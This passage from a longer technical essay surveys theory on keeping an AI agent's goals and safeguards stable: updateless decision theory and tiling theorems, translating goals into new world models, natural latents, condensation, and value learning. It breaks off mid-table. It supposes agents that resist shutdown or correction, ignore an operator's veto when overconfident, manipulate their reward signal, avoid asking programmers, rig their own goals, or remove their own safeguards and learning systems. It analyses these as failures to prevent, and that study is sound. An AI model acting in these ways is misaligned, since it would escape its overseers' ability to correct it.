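The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. It judges its options by its prior, the probabilities it had before any observation, and an observation only tells it which decision it now has to make. In the first version, called UDT 1.0, the response to an observation o is

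the action a with the highest E(u, given that my policy responds to o with a)

Here u is utility, E is the expected value under the prior, and a policy is a table with one action for each possible observation. Observations include the agent's memories. In counterfactual mugging, UDT 1.0 pays after heads because tails still has probability ½ under the prior, so paying has an expected value of $45.

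UDT 1.0 chooses one entry of the table at a time, and Dai noticed in 2010 that its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button, forget which one it pressed, learn that this is its second turn, and press again. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected winnings are $2 for green and $4 for red, so it presses red. The same reasoning can lead it to press red on the other turn too.

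Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once:

the policy π with the highest E(u, given that my policy is π)

It compares $10 for two greens with $5 for two reds and chooses green.

Ignoring observations in this way usually leads to the same decisions as updating on them. When the barometer falls, the updateless controller still considers all evenings, including those on which the barometer stays steady. Dry nights with a falling barometer have a prior probability of 0.072, so holding after a fall contributes 0.072 × 10 = 0.72 to the expected score. Releasing contributes 0.24 × 6 = 1.44, where 0.24 is the prior probability of a fall. Dividing both figures by 0.24 gives 3 and 6, the scores that an ordinary Bayesian controller would compare, so both controllers release.

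The two kinds of agent agree whenever a choice in one situation has almost no effect on how likely the various situations are or on how well the agent does in the others. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and first shows the agent some practice tosses. UDT 1.1 uses these tosses as evidence to the same extent that Omega does. If Omega asks what the agent would do after exactly those tosses, UDT 1.1 learns from them and pays only if the probability of heads is at most 10/11. It therefore refuses after ten heads in ten tosses, which put that probability at 11/12. If Omega instead considers what the agent would have done after every sequence of practice tosses it could have seen, UDT 1.1 pays even after ten heads.

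An updateless agent lacks one obvious motive to rewrite itself, because it already acts on the commitments it would have made. But it judges everything by its prior forever. If the prior rules out neighbours who help each other, or misjudges how likely they are, later evidence about neighbours may not correct the agent's choices where updateless and ordinary reasoning differ.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

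Although updateless decision theory is suited to this problem, it had no published tiling theorem until Demski and colleagues supplied one. They define trust between two agents at particular moments, relative to a set of possible modifications. The first agent trusts the second if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to make any of those modifications to the second. An agent's properties tile if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones, where the possible modifications include some that would remove those properties.

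The definition also applies between two agents, as when a person trusts an AI, or an AI trusts people enough not to interfere when they come to correct it. A safety property rarely tiles by itself, because the argument that the agent will keep it relies on other facts about the agent, and those facts must last too. The reservoir invariant likewise had to cover more once the controller could change its release rule.

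In the model, some actions are self-modifications, which force certain entries in the agent's policy table, such as "if the barometer falls tomorrow, release". Each self-modification has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might open its own casing and solder a wire, or it might only pretend to. The effective policy is the table that remains after all the agent's self-modifications take effect, with each self-modification replaced by its twin.

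An agent can't be expected to tile if it does worse by staying as it is. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's success depends only on its effective policy. In a fair world, an agent may do worse because it walked east instead of west, but not because it was written in C++ instead of Python.

In a fair world, others can still respond to what an agent would do, which removes one reason for the agent to change its goal. In Miller and colleagues' example, an AI wants Alice to cooperate. If the AI were updateless and Alice could predict what it would do, it would keep its promise because she cooperates only with an AI that does, so it would not need to add a penalty for broken promises to its goal. But if Alice rewards the AI for having a certain goal, whatever it does, the world is unfair and the theorem doesn't apply.

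The proof for UDT 1.1 is short. Any policy that includes self-modifications has an effective policy that includes none and leads to the same behaviour, so the two are equally good in a fair world. Therefore, no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy that doesn't modify the agent.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the result has little to do with trust. UDT 1.1 fills in the whole table in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. A real agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. Under the Vingean principle, its earlier self should be able to trust that thinking without knowing its conclusion, which makes UDT 1.0 the more interesting case.

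### Trusting a choice that has not been made

UDT 1.0 can fall into traps like the one with the buttons, and an agent in such a trap would gain by rewriting itself. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude these traps. Demski and colleagues first exclude them directly, by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's entries to be at least as good as the corresponding entry in its own. By fairness, the effective policy is as good as the agent's own, so the effective policy's entry for the present observation must be at least as good as any self-modification the agent is considering. That entry is not a self-modification, and the theorem follows. They find this unsatisfying, since the agent trusts itself only because they assume that it judges its own decisions to be good.

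Their third theorem has the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose the controller could open a panel tonight and fix "release" as its response to a falling barometer tomorrow. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modification fixes exactly one entry in the table. It can't be the entry that the agent is using now, and the fixed action can't be another self-modification.
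- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Fixing an entry is worth exactly as much as only pretending to fix it, given that the agent would have taken the fixed action anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions for tonight and tomorrow. If the agent knows only that tomorrow's action will be the one from that pair, it still expects at least the full value of the pair from its best action tonight.
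- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the action that looks best for tomorrow by itself is also tomorrow's half of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that tomorrow it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 selects, although it need not know which one that is.

Write V(a, b) for the expected utility of doing a tonight and b if the barometer falls tomorrow. "Ordinary" actions are those that don't modify the agent. The proof is a chain in which no step lowers the value:

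1. The value of fixing "release" tonight equals V(pretending to fix it, release), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the highest V(a, release) for any ordinary a, because pretending is an ordinary action.
3. This is at most the highest V(a, b) for any ordinary a and any b, because "release" is one possible b.
4. This is at most the highest V(a, tomorrow's half of the best pair), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
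5. This equals the highest V(a, whatever looks best tomorrow by itself), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals the value of the best ordinary action tonight with nothing said about tomorrow, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So fixing the response in advance is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action. The controller has no reason to decide for its later self, even if it doesn't know what that self will decide.

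The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, the controller could still be indifferent to a change in how it responds to observations that have zero probability under its prior.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. Suppose the controller values releasing tomorrow at 7 and holding at 5, but is only 60% sure that tomorrow's calculation will come out the same way. It then values the unknown choice at 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, so fixing "release" tonight looks better. The Faith in Joint Argmax assumption excludes such doubts. Demski and colleagues think the assumption is too strong, because the agent must know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next move in chess before you have found the move. The assumption almost violates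 the Vingean principle, because although the agent doesn't have to predict its successor's actions, its estimates must be as good as if it could.

The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. This would be consistent if the agent had only the imprecise self-knowledge that Christiano et al. describe, but no computer can calculate that kind of self-knowledge, so the agent would still be unrealistic.

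### Agents with unfinished calculations

A realistic version of the theorem would need an agent that hasn't worked out everything its beliefs imply. Demski and colleagues want to build one on logical induction, but an updateless agent judges everything by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. The agent could therefore be bound by commitments that seemed wise only under those beliefs. It should let later calculations correct bad early beliefs, just as UDT 1.1 used the practice tosses when that helped, but nobody has yet found conditions that guarantee this.

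It is also unclear what such an agent observes when it thinks, since its knowledge changes without new input from its sensors. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete list of prices as the observation. But a sentence describing the whole list is longer than any the inductor has priced so far, so the inductor has no useful estimate of how likely that list is.

Sam Eisenstat's answer, which Demski and colleagues describe, is to give these long sentences prices that satisfy the reflection principle by construction. If tomorrow's price list gives φ a price of 0.7, today's price for φ, given that list, is defined as 0.7. Today's unconditional price must also equal the average of φ's possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list. Every change in belief then counts as an ordinary Bayesian update.

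These conditions alone don't produce sensible expectations about learning. Reflection excludes beliefs that drift in a predictable direction, but an agent can satisfy it while expecting to learn nothing. A controller that gives a storm a probability of 0.2 could meet the conditions by expecting 0.7 on some evenings and 0.042 on others, as before. It could also meet them by being certain that tomorrow's probability will be 0.2 again. It would then consider any change impossible. Demski and colleagues note this flaw and conclude that further conditions are needed.

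Demski's interests have since moved from perfecting decision theory towards work closer to that of AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another that represents progress in AI. Both inductors update on what they learn in the ordinary way, so the project does not address the problems that updateless decision theory was meant to solve.

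### Successors that may be damaged, and agents that learn

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain, although real agents can damage themselves by accident or misjudge a rewrite. In Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, presented at the ILIAD conference in 2025, the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This fits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's objection that no firm boundary separates an agent's program from the rest of the world. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

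Scott Garrabrant came up with the idea of letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate, according to writing notes that Demski posted as abramdemski (2025). Communication is a natural remedy for the trap with the buttons, where the agent fails only because it cannot take one choice into account when making the other. Demski also writes in the notes that the first informal proof was wrong and that he restarted the formal draft several times.

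A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace perfect foresight with learning. It is unsigned, but Eduard Kapelko probably wrote it. It appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics whose listed projects include a paper on cyclic ablation, a method for trying to remove deception from a language model. That paper is evidently *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025).

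Its first result concerns the fourth step of the chain. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, fixing that choice in advance can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. The rest of the proof doesn't increase this error. The agent may also be wrong about whether its choices fit together or about how it will decide. If utilities are between 0 and 1, each of these mistakes adds at most the sum of two probabilities that the agent is wrong on that point, one under each of the two descriptions of the later choice that the step compares.

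In the manuscript's next setting, the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly. It follows a design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) that tests hypotheses of the form "do this and you will get at least that much" and relies on those whose guarantees have held. Under further assumptions, the average error up to round T approaches zero as T grows, and so does the average strength of the agent's incentive to modify itself. Every quantity in the bound is one of the agent's own estimates, so the agent can act on them without first forming beliefs about how reliable its beliefs are.

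An average error that approaches zero is a weaker guarantee than an invariant. Suppose the agent makes an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none in between. After a million rounds it has made a thousand errors, and the average is 0.001 and still falling. But the errors never stop, and any of them might lead the agent to remove a safeguard. The stronger guarantee, that the agent chooses correctly in almost all rounds, requires a clear gap between the best option and the next best, and it still allows rare mistakes forever.

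The manuscript gives two ways to complete the proof. One is to assume that what the agent does on one observation is no evidence about what it would do on another. This is a substantial assumption, since the same program makes both choices. In the manuscript's example, the first action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's choice on another observation, and the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better in both cases. But if taking it is evidence that the other choice will be the bad one, the agent compares 0.2 with 0.8 and takes the second.

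This route can replace independence with a condition that the agent can check, though the agent may then settle for a suboptimal policy. Both versions also assume that the best available action is never a self-modification. This assumption is very close to the theorem's intended conclusion, so the theorem mainly proves that the agent's estimates will come to reflect the assumption.

The other route drops both assumptions and requires the agent to explore. The agent must try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. The average reward for each combination must also stay the same over time. The agent never has to modify itself to learn what a modification is worth. Because of Fine-Grained Fairness, it can pretend to make the change, take the action that the change would have forced, and observe the result.

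For the reservoir, though, trying everything would include releasing no water when the level is 10. A fixed layer could block such actions and let the agent explore the rest. The commitment to explore also has to last. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent may remove its own exploration because, judged by its current beliefs, exploring looks worse than not exploring. The manuscript avoids this only by assuming the commitment and limiting each self-modification to a single entry. It does not resolve what happens when a successor has its own beliefs instead of sharing its predecessor's.

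Demski and colleagues expect that theorists can relax the restriction to single entries considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. A permanent self-modification changes the agent's response to infinitely many future observations, either directly or through an endless chain of further changes, but at any time the agent has seen only finitely many of the results. The controller can try a new release rule for a year and compare that year with earlier ones, but it can never learn from experience whether adopting the rule forever was a good decision.

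## When a better world model changes what the goal refers to

The theorems on goal preservation assume that an agent's utility function can score every outcome the agent may come to consider. In those theorems, learning changes the probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes, but not the terms that describe the outcomes. A better world model may change those terms too. The agent can then keep the same formula for its utility function even though nothing in the new model matches the things the function counts.

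Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not what atoms are made of, build an agent to produce diamond. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the utility function counts these atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes a simple way the agent could represent them. Each atom in the agent's model is a record with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The function counts the records of type 6 that list exactly four others of type 6.

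The agent then learns physics that its programmers didn't know. It adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later one made of quantum fields. Neither model contains any records of type 6, so the utility function still runs but returns 0 for every possible future. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, could pass this function on to every successor unchanged.

### Acting on what is left of the old model

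If all of an agent's options score 0 under its new world model, its actions would depend on the tiny probability it still gives to worlds with fundamental carbon atoms, as Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem*. Suppose that probability is one in a million, and that in such a world digging would yield 10 units of diamond and waiting would yield 5. The new model adds 0 to both options, so their expected scores are 0.00001 and 0.000005. The agent therefore digs, just as it would if it were certain of the theory it has almost ruled out.

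Arbital also describes an agent that can consider only worlds made of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation for quantum experiments is that a giant computer, built from atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imagined world outside the simulation, and its behavior in the real world is hard to predict.

A safety invariant can fail in the opposite way, by permitting every action. Suppose the agent must never reduce the amount of diamond in a museum's vault. In the new model that amount is 0 before and after every action, so burning the diamonds satisfies the invariant, and a proof that the agent keeps the invariant would still be valid.

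Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises a reward signal, has a goal of this kind. He rejects the solution because such an agent may manipulate the signal, as Omohundro's robot might with its win counter.

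### The ontology identification problem

An ontology is the set of basic things and properties a model uses to describe the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, calls the general difficulty the ontology identification problem. Measuring how well an agent achieves a goal requires being able to find the things the goal is about in any model of the world the agent might adopt. In the formal theory he discusses, a model can be any program that predicts the agent's observations, and that program need not label anything as an atom.

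The obvious repair is to treat a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but proposes no formula for it. Soares expects many edge cases in matching the goal's terms to the new model. One is carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds but slowly turns into nitrogen. The old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts, because the people who wrote it knew of only one kind of carbon.

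Learning more physics won't settle this either. Arbital compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. People could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about how much to care. So whoever rebinds the goal is choosing between values as well as translating the goal into the new world model.

The problem can also arise without any new physics. People think about an aeroplane in terms of wings, not atoms, and a capable agent would probably also describe the world at several levels of detail. It may find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it learns about quarks. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find them in the new model. If its goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it faces the same problem again.

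### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc looked for a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. In his setting, a model is a machine with finitely many hidden states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state, and that next state determines the probability of each observation. Both models must use the same actions and observations.

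The translation is a map φ that gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states r. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it matches:

new utility of s = Σ φ(r given s) × old utility of r

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and looks for the pair of maps with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and the second map translates that prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction and for the signals. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and a program adjusts the maps until no small change reduces the total.

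In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs gave the matches below, to which the last column adds a different goal:

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third cell |
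|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over as hoped, because the right end has its own signal. The second goal is ambiguous. In the old corridor, the third cell is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 3 is two steps from the left end and cell 4 is one step from the right end. The method sends the agent to cell 4, which is wrong if the programmers meant two steps from the left. The old utility function doesn't record which they meant, since they had no reason to distinguish the two.

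The match is also rough. A step to the right from new cell 3 always leads to cell 4, but translating into the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only about 36% and the right end about 50%. The program found several solutions that no small change could improve, and another measure of mismatch might favour a different one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

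The time step used to compare the old and new models could affect the diamond agent's goal. The old model treats carbon atoms as permanent. Over a one-year step, carbon-14 fits that description almost perfectly, because only about one atom in 8,300 decays. Over a 5,700-year step, half the atoms decay and the fit is poor. De Blanc leaves the question of different time steps to later work.

His most useful suggestion is that, before switching the agent on, designers could fix the translation procedure and apply it to every model the agent might adopt. The utility function would then score every outcome in those models, so the theorem for realistic agents would apply to it. Designers can do this only for models they have thought to include. If the agent had to choose a translation later, trying to preserve its goal would give it little guidance, because the old function doesn't score the new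 states on which the translations disagree.

### Goals with no counterpart

De Blanc's method always produces an answer because φ must match every new state with something old, even when no suitable match exists. Carbon atoms have a close counterpart in nuclear physics, but some concepts have none in the new model. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then comes to understand human consciousness completely and discovers that there are no souls.

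Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, questions the argument that a capable AI will keep its goal. Such an AI has reason both to retain its goal and to improve its world model, but improving the model may undermine its efforts to retain the goal. He suspects that any goal based on present knowledge, such as making human life meaningful, could turn out to be undefined. A fully defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but time may have no end. Most possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience gives little guidance on how good they are.

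Tegmark concludes that only goals expressed in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are guaranteed to stay well defined. None of the physical goals he considers is clearly desirable. Maximising entropy, for example, would eventually leave a uniform universe in which nothing changes.

Even his guarantee for physical quantities seems too strong. A count of carbon atoms would have looked like a physical quantity in 1900, before physicists knew about quantum fields. A goal can still be useful without scoring every arrangement of particles, because an agent that chooses only between futures much like the present needs scores only for those. Missing scores matter more for a very powerful agent, which could bring about futures that nobody considered when writing the goal.

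Tegmark also argues that an AI that understood itself might find its goal banal and subvert it, as people subvert their genes' "goal" of reproduction by using contraceptives. This comparison is weaker because people who use contraceptives have not abandoned a goal they once held. As he says himself, people are loyal to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures that wanted other things, which is a problem with installing a goal, not with keeping it.

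### Natural latents

Some concepts may be guaranteed to have a counterpart in a new model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when one model's latent variables, the unobserved quantities it uses to explain observations, must also be recoverable from any other model that predicts the same observations.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are detailed descriptions of the two halves of a stone, and the old model's latent variable Λ is the stone's material, either diamond or graphite. For simplicity, let the material be the only thing the halves have in common. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

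- **Mediation.** Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so one half provides no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent must determine Λ. Suppose a quantum model's latent variable did not determine whether the stone was diamond. Examining one half would then answer that question and so provide information about the other half, which contradicts the halves' independence given the variable. The quantum model must therefore determine whether the stone is diamond, even if it contains no records of type 6.

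They also prove the converse, that among latent variables satisfying mediation, only natural latents are certain to translate. A rival model could use X₁ as its latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. For Λ to be recoverable from that model, X₁ must determine Λ. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine Λ, so Λ is a natural latent.

A utility function that depends only on natural latents would keep a definite value in every model that meets these conditions. This would help with de Blanc's opening example, in which an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature and then adopts quantum physics. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be measured from any sizeable part, and once it is known, the details of separate parts are almost independent.

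The diamond agent's goal is harder to secure, because it depends on the amount of diamond as well as the material. No one can tell from half of a stone how many atoms are in the rest of the world. The designers would have to divide the world into small regions, show that "this region is diamond" is natural in each, and add up the results.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, the other model leaves at most this much uncertainty about Λ:

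ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer. This is equivalent to a 1.6% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong.

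Such an error could matter a great deal to an optimising agent, because the bound is an average over the situations the models predict, whereas the agent searches for futures with unusually high scores. It might find a material that is easy to make and counts as diamond only because the translation is wrong.

The theorem also requires the two models to agree about X₁ and X₂. An agent usually adopts a new model because the old one predicted something badly, but the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly. Both models must divide these parts into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, so some of the old ontology has to survive. The theorem proves that a translation exists, but the agent still has to find it.

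Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two laboratories each report whether a stone is pure, and they agree 75% of the time. Neither report determines anything about the other with certainty. The old model might explain the reports by a hidden "purity", but a new model could predict them equally well without determining that quantity. A goal of maximising purity might then have no definite meaning in the new model.

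Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. This is encouraging for everyday concepts, but it is weaker evidence about a successor that has rebuilt its model of physics, because those minds and networks learned about much the same world at much the same level of detail.

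### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts instead of one variable at a time. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk, where clerks keep notebooks tagged with the questions each one helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

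Suppose visitors ask how hard diamond is and how well it conducts heat. Each answer takes 10 pages, 6 of which describe the same crystal structure. If each question has its own notebook, a visitor who asks both needs 20 pages. A single combined notebook reduces this to 14, but then a visitor who asks only one question also needs 14. The best arrangement separates out "crystal structure" as a concept, with its own 6-page notebook, and puts the rest of each answer in a 4-page notebook, so one question takes 10 pages and both take 14.

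A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions requires fetching no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same material approximately correspond. If an agent's old and new models were both nearly perfect condensations of the answers to the same questions, the new model would roughly determine the old one's concepts. A goal stated in those concepts could then carry over to the new model, even if it used several concepts at different levels.

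But some material has no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. One example is a pair of switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up. Any two of these three facts are unrelated, yet together they determine the third. If each fact has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about all three gets three bits when two would do. If the clerks keep only the two switch notebooks, a visitor who asks only about the lamp gets two bits when one would do. No arrangement is best for both visitors, so Eisenstat's theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents would organise these facts the same way.

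Demski is enthusiastic about condensation but doubts that it is a good model of thought. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. Its rules about tags and multiple questions are important for the results, but he finds them hard to justify on other grounds. He also notes that choosing the starting variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. Like natural latents, condensation therefore needs the old and new models to share something from the beginning.

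In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions weak enough to hold in interesting cases but strong enough to make concepts nearly unique. One difficult case is a random walk, in which a quantity goes up or down by one at each step. One model might summarise the walk by its positions at certain times, and another by its positions at different times. The two sets of variables do not match one to one, but a few variables in one model are enough to estimate each variable in the other fairly well.

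That weaker relation may be enough for a goal. The diamond agent doesn't need a single quantum concept that corresponds to "carbon atom", as long as it can calculate the old quantity from the new model with little error. But Eisenstat says the theory still needs less artificial examples and a better account of where its theorems apply.

### When the translation fails

If a new model lacks the goal's concepts, neither theory determines what the agent should want instead. Designers can at least prevent a failed translation from being mistaken for success. The museum's rule could require the agent, before it does anything to the vault, to identify the diamonds in its current model and prove that they will remain. If the model had no records of type 6, this rule would block the action instead of permitting it. But an agent with better physics might have to leave the vault alone until someone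 supplied a translation.

The museum's stones could also help the agent test a translation. If the agent knows that the objects in a display case are diamonds, a translation that finds no diamond there must be wrong. Soares suggests something similar for goals learned from labelled examples. The system would keep the original examples and use each improved model to reinterpret what the labels referred to. He thinks this is promising but needs new ideas, particularly about building models with several levels of description. Checking against familiar stones would catch a translation that overlooks ordinary carbon, but if none of the stones contained carbon-14, the check wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 should count.

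## Goals that are themselves learned from evidence

An agent cannot learn from physics whether carbon-14 should count as diamond, but it can learn this from the people who want the diamond. Designers could therefore leave the goal open and fix only the rule the agent uses to learn it from people. The agent's aims would change with the evidence, while the rule would stay the same through every self-modification.

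### A fixed rule for an uncertain goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that has several candidate utility functions and doesn't know which is correct. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule for such an agent as choosing the action a with the highest

Σ P(w given e and a) × [ Σ u(w) × P(u is correct given w) ]

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, each a complete course of events, and e is the evidence so far. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions u. A function is "correct" if it satisfies the designers' rule, for example because the operators endorse it. Each world includes everything people will ever tell the agent, so the candidates' probabilities can differ from world to world.

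The inner sum assigns each world a single number, so it is a utility function, and it never changes. The agent only learns which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to this function, so a realistic agent would keep its learning rule.

A cruder design lacks this protection. Soares describes a system that changes how it rates outcomes as it receives training examples, but always acts on its current ratings. Suppose it gives a high rating to robots that imitate happy people, and expects further examples to lower that rating. It may then remove its own learning system because, by its current ratings, learning from those examples would lead to worse outcomes.

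### What a correction is worth

An agent that follows Dewey's rule can gain from being corrected. Suppose the reservoir's controller could generate more electricity by flooding a meadow. It assigns a 60% chance to the townspeople not minding, which would make the plan worth 10, and a 40% chance to their minding, which would make it worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the controller first shows the plan to an operator who knows whether the townspeople mind and can veto it, the controller gets 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an expected value of 6. The veto raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so the controller has a reason to keep the veto working.

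This gain disappears as the controller becomes certain. At 100% confidence, the plan is worth 10 with or without the operator. If the operator makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the controller does better by acting alone once its confidence exceeds 95%. At 99%, acting alone is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.4. Even after a veto, the controller would calculate an 84% chance that the town didn't mind.

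Ignoring the operator is reasonable if the controller's confidence is justified. But a fault in the learning rule could make the controller confident and wrong, and it would then ignore the people who could correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to stop any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to find out which drugs satisfy people most, but it would resist being switched off while it drugged them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

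The calculation is a version of the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the game assumes an agent already trying to serve a person's utility function, and that such an agent is hard to build. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents will usually treat their goals as settled, so the argument from uncertainty won't apply to them. It also acknowledges Christiano's opposing view, that rewarding deference in training could make deference self-reinforcing, and says that no result yet shows which view is right.

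### Choosing what to learn

The main danger is that the agent can influence the evidence. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that can bake one cake or kill three people. It gives a 50% probability to each of two goals, one scored by the number of cakes and the other by the number of deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is correct. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

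An agent that judges the future by its present mixture of goals expects 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1 from asking the programmers and 1.5 from not asking, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's rule corrects this by judging each future by the goal the agent would have there. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. The agent then avoids asking, because the rule changes its goal only when someone gives the answer, and not asking is still worth 1.5.

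Armstrong's first remedy requires that no action change the expected probability that a given goal is correct. This is van Fraassen's reflection principle applied to goals. For example, an agent that knows it will be told that cake is the correct goal must already value cake.

That condition is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. If someone tells it that the correct goal is the harder one, its expected score falls from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids hearing this. The condition still holds, because each goal still has a probability of 50%. Armstrong therefore requires the probabilities to stay the same on average given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He doubts that anyone yet knows how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, and thinks it may be too strict to be useful.

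### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into a general theory. A reward function R gives each complete history a score, and a learning process gives each reward function a probability after each history h. The average reward function that the agent has learned by the end of h is

e(h) = Σ P(R given h) × R

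A learning process is unriggable if, from every point in the agent's life, the expected value of e(h) is the same no matter which policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can steer its own goal in a direction it chooses.

A stronger requirement is that the agent's goal depend only on facts about the environment that it can discover but not change. If μ stands for a possible environment, the process is uninfluenceable when some fixed assignment of goals to environments gives

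P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given h)

In their example, a child lets one parent decide whether the child will become a banker or a doctor. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child with the banker's goal can score 10, while one with the doctor's goal can score only 1, so the child asks the mother. The child isn't learning anything, since choosing a parent amounts to choosing a goal.

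Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under either goal:

| Parent asked | Banker's score | Doctor's score | If the answer sets the goal | If the father's view is always the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
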